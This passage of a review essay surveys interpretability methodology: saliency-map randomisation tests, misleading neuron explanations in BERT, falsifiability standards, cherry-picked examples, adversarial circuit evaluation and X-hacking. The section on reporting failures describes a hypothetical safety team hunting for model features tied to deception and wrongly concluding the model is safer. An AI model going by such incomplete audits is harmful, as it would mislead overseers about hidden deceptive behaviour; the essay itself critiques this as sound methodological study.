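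Räuker and colleagues consider it somewhat more rigorous to make a simple prediction and check it, for example that the neuron will be active more reliably on images with dogs than on images without. This can refute the hypothesis, but a neuron can pass the check and still respond mostly to other things. Suppose it is active on 90% of dog photographs and 5% of all others. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show dogs, it will be active on 90 photographs with dogs and 495 without, so about 85% of the photographs that activate it contain no dog. The check also can't distinguish a response to dogs from a response to things that often appear with them, such as leads and lawns, unless the collection includes photographs of those things without dogs. It also establishes only a correlation, so the neuron's activity may have no effect on the network's output.

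Ablation can test the hypothesis that a neuron detects dogs. If the neuron does so robustly and uniquely, Räuker and colleagues write, removing it should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs. A drop in accuracy only on dogs is good evidence that the classifier relied on the neuron for those images. However, removing a neuron that detects floppy ears might cause the same drop, because few other classes have them. The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because networks contain redundant neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing. Averaging a neuron's effect over many combinations of other removed neurons can address this redundancy, but it takes more computation and can still mislead about causes.

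Räuker and colleagues most value evidence that an interpretation helps someone do something useful with the network, such as designing a new input that fools it or editing it to change its behaviour in a predicted way. A researcher might predict that pasting a floppy ear onto a photograph of a cat will make the classifier answer "dog". This is a demanding test because the interpretation has to hold for an image that nobody has tried. It also rules out accurate interpretations that have no practical use. But pasting on the ear would work equally well whether the neuron stood for dogs or for ears. A useful explanation can also be false, as in the fictional system Jacovi and Goldberg described, whose highlights were random.

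However thoroughly a researcher tests an interpretation, the result holds only for the kind of data used in the test. A neuron that behaves as predicted on photographs may behave differently on drawings. Räuker and colleagues therefore want interpretations to come with a measure of confidence, which researchers can get by repeating the analysis, comparing its results with a random baseline or deliberately searching for cases where the interpretation fails.

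### Leavitt and Morcos on unverified intuition

Two years earlier, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tried to explain why researchers so often stop at the picture. They think people apply intuitions from simple systems to complicated ones without checking that they still hold. Their example is the bell curve, where most values lie close to the middle. But if someone draws 1,000 values from it and treats them as the coordinates of a point, the point will almost certainly lie between 29 and 34 standard deviations from the centre. Many such points form a thin shell, with almost none near the middle.

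The same problem can arise with images meant to show what a neuron responds to. Leavitt and Morcos use an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random static. A method that generates the neuron's "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square, which corresponds to the empty middle of the bubble, even though the neuron responds most strongly to images that look like television static.

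Leavitt and Morcos describe five obstacles to better research. The main one is that researchers rarely state hypotheses specific enough to be proved wrong. They are also drawn to visualisations, because a striking picture can make them feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the picture is faithful. They don't verify that their methods pick out anything the network depends on. They inspect examples when they should measure, which makes it easy to choose examples that suit them, even unintentionally. And they neglect controlled experiments on whether explanations help people.

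To show what a better hypothesis looks like, Leavitt and Morcos rewrite a single claim about feature-selective neurons, meaning neurons that respond mainly to one feature of the input:

| Strength | Hypothesis | What is wrong or right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict |
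| Weak | If selectivity matters, feature-selective neurons should exist | It can fail, but some may exist by chance or without mattering |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | It names a cause, an experiment and an outcome |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on patterns across neurons, removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons | It predicts where the damage will occur and how much, and sets out a rival explanation |

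By this standard, looking for dog-like pictures tests only the weak hypothesis. The strong hypothesis is much better, mainly because it includes a rival hypothesis, but Leavitt and Morcos slightly overstate what it does. They say it separates what is necessary for accuracy from what is sufficient, although they warn elsewhere that ablating single neurons can't show whether selectivity is sufficient.

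### Saliency maps of random networks

Leavitt and Morcos support their argument with two case studies, one on saliency maps and one on single neurons. The most important evidence in the first is an experiment from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a saliency method produces the same map for it as for a trained network, the map cannot show what the trained network learned.

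Adebayo and colleagues started with Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They replaced its weights with random values in 17 blocks, from the output back to the input, and computed new maps after each block. In a variation, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They also tested smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They compared maps using two measures of visual similarity and rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

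In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the digits and clothes, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks do no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then compared the maps from these networks with those from a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | How it produces a map | Result |
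|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculates how much the score changes with each pixel | Passed both tests |
| GradCAM | Weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their effect on the score | Passed both tests |
| Guided BackProp | Calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed: random weights barely changed the map |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided BackProp map | Failed in the same way |
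| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Mixed |

In the mixed cases, the maps looked much the same after randomisation, but their signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, no longer matched. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the maps from the trained and the partly random network remained similar, and a bird's outline was still visible after they had randomised several blocks. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The outline survives because both methods multiply the gradient by the picture. In the digit images, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit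 stands out for any network.

Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no neural network. Adebayo and colleagues explained this for a very simple network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter results around it are positive. In a uniform area the filter results are all the same, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the gradient changes, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random. They suggest only tentatively that deeper networks behave similarly.

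The experiment supports Rudin's suspicion about the husky and the flute, and it shows that visual inspection can be a poor guide. People also notice edges in a picture, so a map of edges will seem to agree with human judgement. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this may be why saliency maps have helped users so little. They cite a 2017 experiment in which the maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and a 2020 experiment in which they helped only weakly.

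Some of Leavitt and Morcos's other evidence against saliency maps is weaker. They object to methods that give different maps for two networks with identical outputs across a dataset. But two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, and faithful maps should then differ.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result for Guided BackProp depends on the images used. A standard digit image contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights it. A random network may well preserve enough of the image for its map to highlight the digit too. The two maps then look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly. Many ImageNet photographs have a similar problem because they show one central object that matches the label.

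They therefore designed tasks in which they knew what a correct map would look like. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the first task, Guided BackProp highlighted the digit or the added shape, whichever the network had learned to name. In the second, it highlighted the espresso and not the baboon. Maps from random networks looked clearly different.

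This refutes any general claim that Guided BackProp ignores the model. But for an ordinary photograph of one object, the map may still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also rely mainly on example maps, which readers have to compare by eye. They conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

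Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a more technical objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a saliency method that scores poorly on the randomisation test. They compared that test with another check, in which they blurred the regions that a map marked as most important and measured how far the classifier's score fell. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided BackProp and several versions of LRP did much better on the blurring check than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test had favoured the gradient-based methods over Guided BackProp.

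One of the two reasons Binder and colleagues give for the disagreement is that noisy maps score well on the test. A useless method that returned a new random pattern of dots each time would get an almost perfect score, because its maps before and after randomisation would have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which helps them pass.

Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network as it was. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 labels remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should change very little. Even without skip connections, strong activations from the lower layers tend to dominate. Suppose a random layer receives two groups of activations, equal in number, and the values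 in one are at least ten times those in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that if a neuron's input from the stronger group is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to that neuron.

The first reason is a serious problem for anyone who uses the test to rank methods. The second explains only part of what happened in 2018, because Adebayo and colleagues eventually randomised every layer, including the lowest, and Guided BackProp's maps still hardly changed. Binder and colleagues admit that blurring is also an imperfect standard, because it shows the classifier images unlike any it was trained on. They accept that changing a model should change its explanation, but they recommend the randomisation test only for deciding whether randomisation has any effect on the maps, not for choosing between two methods that pass.

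Researchers still use the test in roughly this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism and keeps the test as a complementary diagnostic. SplitLRP, one of the methods it covers, gave almost identical maps after the last three layers of a classifier were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The second objection by Binder and colleagues applies to this apparent failure, because the lower layers were intact.

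### A neuron with several meanings

In their second case study, Leavitt and Morcos question whether the properties of single neurons explain how a network behaves. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues reported a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Two years later, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest removed it and found that the network detected sentiment nearly as well as before. In earlier work, Leavitt and Morcos had trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, which is high in neurons that respond much more to inputs with some labels than to inputs with others. The networks performed nearly as well without it, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance. However, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features harmed performance more than removing less selective ones. Class selectivity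 is also a narrow property, since a neuron that detects curves may be very specific and still respond to inputs with many different labels.

A few months after the case study, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) published the best-known demonstration of how a neuron's top examples can mislead, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied a Google language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as the activation of a neuron. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters were taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one dataset would probably have been satisfied with the explanation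 it suggested.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences had something in common. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted combination of all 768 numbers. The rest were ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random sample:

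| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators found patterns far more often in the top sentences than in random samples, so the patterns were real. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. The last row also shows the risk of relying on one annotator, who would have seen a pattern in about a third of the random samples. The patterns also changed with the data. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

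"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces most of the illusion that a direction encodes a single concept to the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, and it puts the four datasets in largely separate regions. The top ten sentences in any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other. Similarly, the ten northernmost addresses may all be student flats in one city and warehouses in another, although "north" means neither. Part of the illusion also came from the annotators, some of whom found patterns much more readily than others.

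Bolukbasi and colleagues did find neurons with a more stable meaning. They took 915 common words and checked, for each word and neuron, whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the pairs showed this pattern. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. Someone who studied only one dataset would have found at least twelve times as many relationships as held in all four.

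The annotation study was small and covered only the model's final layer, apart from an informal look at two others. Its advice to test interpretations on several datasets is still sound. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice in studying neurons that make a particular next word more likely. The prompts that most activated these neurons came from at least two of the collections in a large mixture of texts. Using more than one collection makes a consistent pattern more convincing, but two is a low minimum, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron most active in one kind of text could still mislead.

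### In defence of looking first

Leavitt and Morcos still consider intuition essential for building understanding, and they would always prefer an intuitive method to an otherwise equal unintuitive one. A visualisation can suggest a hypothesis for a different method to test. But they ask researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, or in their words, to "question their 'wow'".

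Olah and Jermyn, two researchers at Anthropic, gave a stronger defence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024). They argue that interpretability is too young to copy the habits of mature sciences. A physicist can design a measurement to decide between two well-understood theories, but interpretability researchers often don't yet know which theories to consider. They can't find these theories by measuring a single number, just as nobody could count cells until someone had seen them under a microscope.

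Olah and Jermyn are particularly wary of papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property and then measure it with great care. These papers take no such care to establish that the metric tracks the property, which is the doubtful part. Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own group's work on extracting features from networks. The summary statistics for a new technique looked promising, and the researchers did not discover that the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features themselves.

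The results on saliency maps give this warning some support. Leavitt and Morcos praise Adebayo and colleagues for reaching most of their conclusions with a simple rank correlation. For Integrated Gradients, however, that correlation stayed high or fell to zero depending on whether it took the signs of the attributions into account. The correlation was informative because there was a random network to compare with and someone had thought about what the signs meant.

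Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Their main safeguard is to look for a pattern too detailed to be noise or an effect of the instrument, which they call the signal of structure. The cells Robert Hooke drew in the seventeenth century qualify, and would even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn apply this standard to the weights between curve-detecting neurons. They say saliency maps don't meet it because the structure in the map may come from the original picture.

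This is a reasonable standard for deciding that a structure exists, but it doesn't settle what the structure is. The song titles that activated neuron 221 formed a pattern too neat to be noise, yet it gave the wrong idea of the neuron. The pattern came from the Quora questions and from BERT's tendency to group similar sentences. Olah and Jermyn do say that researchers must consider every possible source of a structure, and they allow that people could "argue over interpretation" of the curve detectors. Their defence therefore justifies publishing a striking observation before anyone can explain it, but it doesn't justify calling the neuron a song-title detector.

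### Three standards and four families of methods

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also argue that a claim about a network should be falsifiable, meaning that some targeted test could prove it wrong. They add that it should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on different data, and predictive, so that researchers can use it to forecast how the model will behave in untested conditions.

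The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. It chooses the masculine *el*, and a researcher finds a neuron that causes the choice. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is inferring gender from profession, or it might represent "male". The researcher can't tell which by repeating the experiment on sentences like those in the training data. Testing a sentence about a woman who is a doctor could help, because the two interpretations predict different activations for it.

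Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards: sparse autoencoders, probing, concept bottleneck models and attention weights. Concept bottleneck models are networks trained to identify concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of disease in an x-ray, and to base their answers on those concepts. Attention weights show how strongly a language model draws on each earlier word.

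| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three criteria. Sparse autoencoders do badly on reproducibility because their latents depend on the training data. In one case that Lee and colleagues cite, a latent associated with refusing requests in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. Concept bottleneck models do well on falsifiability because an expert can change a concept and see whether the model's answer changes. When experts did this for knee x-rays, arthritis predictions improved, but a list of knee concepts is little use for other tasks.

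The ratings are rough, partly because falsifiability is a property of claims more than of methods. For example, a researcher can use attention weights to predict precisely what will happen if the model can no longer use a certain word, and that prediction can fail. The "yes" for probing also needs care, because a probe can find the same information every time even if the network never uses it. Lee and colleagues themselves say that a finding can be falsifiable and reproducible without being a sufficient basis for changing a model. In the translation example, the readings "doctor" and "male" both fit the original data, and an engineer who picked the wrong one would try to correct a bias that the neuron does not have.

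## What goes wrong when researchers report their best examples?

A paper on a new interpretability method usually shows what the method found for a handful of neurons, circuits or images. If the researchers chose those examples because the results looked good, and don't report how many others they tried, they are cherry-picking. Leavitt and Morcos noted that people can do this without meaning to. Readers who take the examples as typical will overestimate the method. If most researchers write papers this way, the methods with the best single results will get the attention, and those may not be the ones that work most often.

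### What one good example is worth

Suppose a method convincingly explains only 10% of a network's neurons. A researcher who tries it on 20 random neurons has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of failing on all of them, and an 88% chance of finding at least one successful example to put in a figure.

Readers can learn very little from the figure about how good the method is. A method that works on 60% of neurons would almost certainly produce a convincing example in 20 attempts, but one that works on 10% would have an 88% chance of doing so. A reader who started out thinking the two success rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 53%. That probability would be 86% if the researcher had picked one neuron at random, promised to publish whatever came out, and got the same convincing account of the same neuron. The better method would be six times as likely to produce that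 result.

Some convincing examples will also be false. In the study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, both annotators saw a pattern in about 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Someone who looked through 20 such sets would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in which both annotators saw a pattern.

### Best, average and worst cases

Suppose researchers compare two explanation methods on many tasks, with scores from 0 to 1:

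| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.95 on one task in ten, 0.2 on the rest | 0.6 on every task |
| Best case | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.6 |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Method B is more than twice as good on average, but if each paper shows only its best result, A looks far better. After trying just seven randomly chosen tasks, A's inventors are more likely than not to have found one where it excels. This is Goodhart's law with the best score as the metric, and researchers who use published best results to choose what to develop next will tend to build on A.

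Method A could still be the better choice for someone who can check each result with little effort and throw away the failures. But an auditor who has to decide whether a particular model is safe can't choose the easy cases and may not recognise a failure.

Stephen Casper, who worked on the *Toward Transparent AI* survey with Räuker, argued in 2023 that cherry-picking had pushed interpretability research towards best-case performance. He thought that relying on intuition added a further bias towards methods that explain simple mechanisms, because people are most easily convinced by mechanisms they can grasp. But engineers use neural networks mainly for problems whose solutions nobody knows how to write down.

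Casper's targets included *Zoom In*, a 2020 article in which Chris Olah and colleagues described several circuits in an image classifier, including one that detects curves. A large network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks. Casper objected that Olah and colleagues had picked a few with suggestive connections, made no correction for how many they could have picked, and built a story around each. He considered the stories good hypotheses, and he conceded that later work left little doubt about the curve detectors. But one sound example is weak evidence of how well the same approach would work on a randomly chosen part of the network. Casper also admitted to opening his own papers with the most flattering examples.

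Researchers can cherry-pick tasks as well as neurons. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that completes sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives some milk to someone. The model correctly continues with "Mary". By their account, the circuit finds all the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. Casper tried a story in which Alice reminds Bob that Charlie wants roller skates for Charlie's birthday, and Bob then gives someone roller skates. Only Alice's name appears once, so the rule would give "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answered "Charlie". The circuit may well explain how the model completes the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied, but it does not explain the model's wider ability to work out who receives something.

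### How common is it?

To avoid choosing his own examples, Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title that was accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. He found four and judged that none tied its evaluation to anything of practical value. The selection method is fair, but the sample is tiny. Even if half of all interpretability papers met his standard, four chosen at random would all fail it about 6% of the time. He was also the only judge, and he was looking for practical usefulness, which a paper can lack without any cherry-picking.

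In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33% of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable. A quantitative evaluation was included in 58% of the papers and a user study in 22%. About 5% of the papers had a user study with experts in the field where the method would be used. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

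The 33% does not measure cherry-picking, because researchers who show only examples may have drawn them at random, and researchers who report scores may have picked the tasks. It may also be slightly too high, since Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices. The 58% is weak evidence of thorough evaluation, because in 73 of the papers researchers measured only one of the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues want from an explanation. Often that property was coherence, or how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe, which concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness.

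Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the database Scopus, of which 253 had a phrase such as "human feedback" or "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested explanations on people.

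This search can't fully support the paper's title. It looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "trial" and "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure would be only 7%. But Nauta and colleagues found 22% for new methods at leading conferences, which is about 30 times Suh and colleagues' original figure. The findings about the 128 papers that did test explanations on people are more useful. In 13, the researchers didn't report how many people took part. In many others, they simply asked participants whether the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

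### Anthropic's disclosure

Some researchers now report how often their methods fall short. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic investigated how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They replaced part of the model with a trained substitute, which used 30 million features, similar to the latents of an SAE, instead of neurons. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influenced one another and the answer. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successes, which they called "undoubtedly a biased sample", and wrote that even in these cases their explanations captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

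The estimate is rough, because the researchers judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying" and chose which prompts to try. It is still far more informative than no estimate. Anyone who applies the method to similar prompts should expect to learn little from about three in four of them.

The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), gives a more precise figure for a narrower question. The researchers tested how often the substitute, used in a smaller 18-layer model, led to the same next word as the original. It did so on 50% of randomly sampled prompts. They had left out prompts that the original model got wrong and those on which it was at least 80% confident, which they considered boring. Because they state these rules, readers know which prompts the 50% covers.

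### Can one good example be enough?

Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. One case is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing these features at the line break changed the probability of the final word. If Claude planned that rhyme, then it can plan, however many other poems the researchers tried first. Olah and Jermyn defend Hooke's drawings of cells on the same grounds.

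This is a good reply to the charge of cherry-picking if the evidence for the single case is still strong after allowing for how many cases were searched to find it. If a test wrongly confirms a mechanism 5% of the time, a researcher who runs it on 40 prompts should expect about two false discoveries. To limit this risk, Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of altering them, and tried to leave the follow-up experiments until after they had chosen the case.

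Some of their experiments also had results that would be hard to get by luck. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". The researchers then suppressed its features for Texas and switched on features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A mistaken account of the features would be unlikely to predict that word, so it matters little how many other prompts the researchers had looked at first.

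An existence proof shows only that something happens sometimes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the substitute model may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not have planned. The couplet therefore shows that a language model can plan ahead, but not that Claude usually does.

### Reporting the failures

Safety claims are often claims that a model does not do something, and no number of good examples can establish that. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE latents that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But it never examined the latents with harmless-sounding descriptions, which can also influence deception. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state what fraction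 of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, and with which tools.

A random sample would make that fraction more useful. If the team drew 1,000 latents at random from a million and found none that contributed to deception, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the million did, which could still mean about 3,000 latents. The team might therefore do best to take both samples, one to find latents that are likely to contribute and the other to estimate how many remain.

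Researchers who test many latents can also correct for the number of tests. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. A copy has the same statistical relations to the other latents as the original, but carries no extra information about the property that researchers want to predict. A latent counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its copy for predicting that property. The method yielded 129 discoveries with the permitted share of false ones set at 10%, or about 13. This limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the analysis, so this particular list could contain more. A latent that passes the test can also have the wrong description.

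### Searching for the worst cases

An average over random inputs can hide a few inputs on which an explanation fails badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such inputs for three published circuits. One is Wang's circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Another, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a small four-layer model, supplies the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

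For each circuit, they ran the model on one input but replaced whatever the connections outside the circuit contributed with their contributions on a second input. If the circuit does all the work, this should hardly affect the model's prediction. They measured the effect as the KL divergence

*D* = Σ *M*(*w*) · log( *M*(*w*) / *C*(*w*) )

where *M*(*w*) is the probability that the full model gives to the next word *w*, and *C*(*w*) is the probability when only the circuit sees the real input. *D* is zero if the two always agree. If the full model were certain of a word, a *D* of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that word a 55% chance, and a *D* of 8.83 would mean a chance of about 1 in 7,000.

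They tested each circuit on a million matched pairs of inputs and a million free pairs. In a matched pair, the second input resembled the first as closely as in the original research, so for the names circuit only the names differed. In a free pair, the second input could be any other input for the same task.

| Circuit | Pairs | Average *D* | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
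| Python parameters | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Names | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

With matched pairs, the names circuit has a fairly low average error, but its worst error is 15 times as high. The sentences it fails on look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model answers "Stephen", while the circuit confidently answers "Jacob". The circuit for years does much better. Even in its ten worst free pairs, its most likely answer matches the full model's.

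The results for free pairs are harder to interpret. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the test is fair because the place and the object play no part in Wang's account of the names circuit, so changing them should do no harm. But some of the bad results come from particular replacements. Seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit used the same second input, which had a parameter called "file", and in most of them the circuit output "file". Some part of the model outside the circuit evidently carries parameter names, but this may matter less when the model runs normally.

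Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also suggest that the names circuit does especially badly with romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. They found some support for this when they grouped all the results by object. However, the ten worst free pairs contain only six different sentences, three of them about basketballs, so it is as easy to read too much into the worst examples as into the best.

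This kind of search finds the worst case in a sample, which may not be the worst case overall. By their calculation, a researcher needs about 1,300 random inputs to set a reasonably tight limit on the error that holds for 95% of inputs with 95% confidence, and about 31,000 for 99.9% of inputs with 99.9% confidence. Neither limit covers inputs that the researcher never thought to include. The sentences for the names circuit, for example, mention only eight different objects.

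Researchers can also look separately at the inputs that matter most. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the warning that overall scores can hide failures on individual inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measures how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model, with separate scores for prompts the model gets right and wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a circuit is always right. They agree on 90% of prompts, but the circuit reproduces none of the model's mistakes, so it wouldn't help a developer who is trying to fix them.

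### Choosing the model to suit the explanation

Random samples and worst-case tests assume that the model is fixed. A researcher who is free to choose the model can look for one that gives the explanation they want. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report only the ones with significant results. An X-hacker trains many models, keeps the accurate ones and reports whichever has the most convenient explanation. The large Rashomon sets that Rudin hopes for make this possible, because they contain many different models of nearly equal accuracy.

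Suppose a medical dataset records each patient's weight in the morning and evening. One model might use only the morning weight, a second only the evening weight, and a third the average of the two, all with nearly the same accuracy. A faithful explanation would give morning weight all the credit in the first model, none in the second and half in the third. An analyst who wanted to report that morning weight is irrelevant could publish only the second model. The explanation would be true of that model, but readers would probably take it as a fact about patients.

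Sharma and colleagues tried this on 23 standard datasets. They measured the importance of each feature with SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary model with default settings and noted its most important feature. They then ran model-selection software for an hour and looked for more accurate models in which that feature was no longer in the top three. They found none for about a third of the datasets. For roughly another third, the feature had dropped out of the top three in nearly all the more accurate models, so an analyst could have ended up with such a model by accident.

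They also wrote software that searched for models with both high accuracy and low importance. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those. The direction of an effect could also change. In data on heart disease, some models linked greater height to lower risk, but the less accurate default model did not.

X-hacking does not work on every feature. For 20 of the 92 features the software tried to play down, it found no model that was accurate enough. Simulations suggest that a feature resists X-hacking when no other feature carries the same information. The models also only had to be more accurate than a model with default settings, and a careful reviewer might ask for more. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has X-hacked a published result. They suggest that an auditor with access to the data could train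 many reasonable models and check whether the reported importance is an outlier among them.

Even with a single fixed model, there may be several true explanations to choose from. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. In one example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have accepted her if she had been a man earning €28,000, or if she had been 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. A lender that has promised to give the explanation with the fewest changes must give the first, which mentions gender. But if the lender can look at both explanations before announcing a rule, it can choose to give the one closest to her real situation by a standard measure of distance.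 That is the second explanation, by a small margin (1.025 against 1.044), and it doesn't mention gender.

Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the best one under the rule that actually governed the choice. An auditor sees only the rule the lender states. Even full access to the lender's procedure helps little, because valid explanations often vary more among themselves than cherry-picked ones differ from honest ones. Hinns and colleagues therefore favour standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. Sharma and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers publish their analysis plan before they start, though the plan would have to cover every model and setting the software might try.

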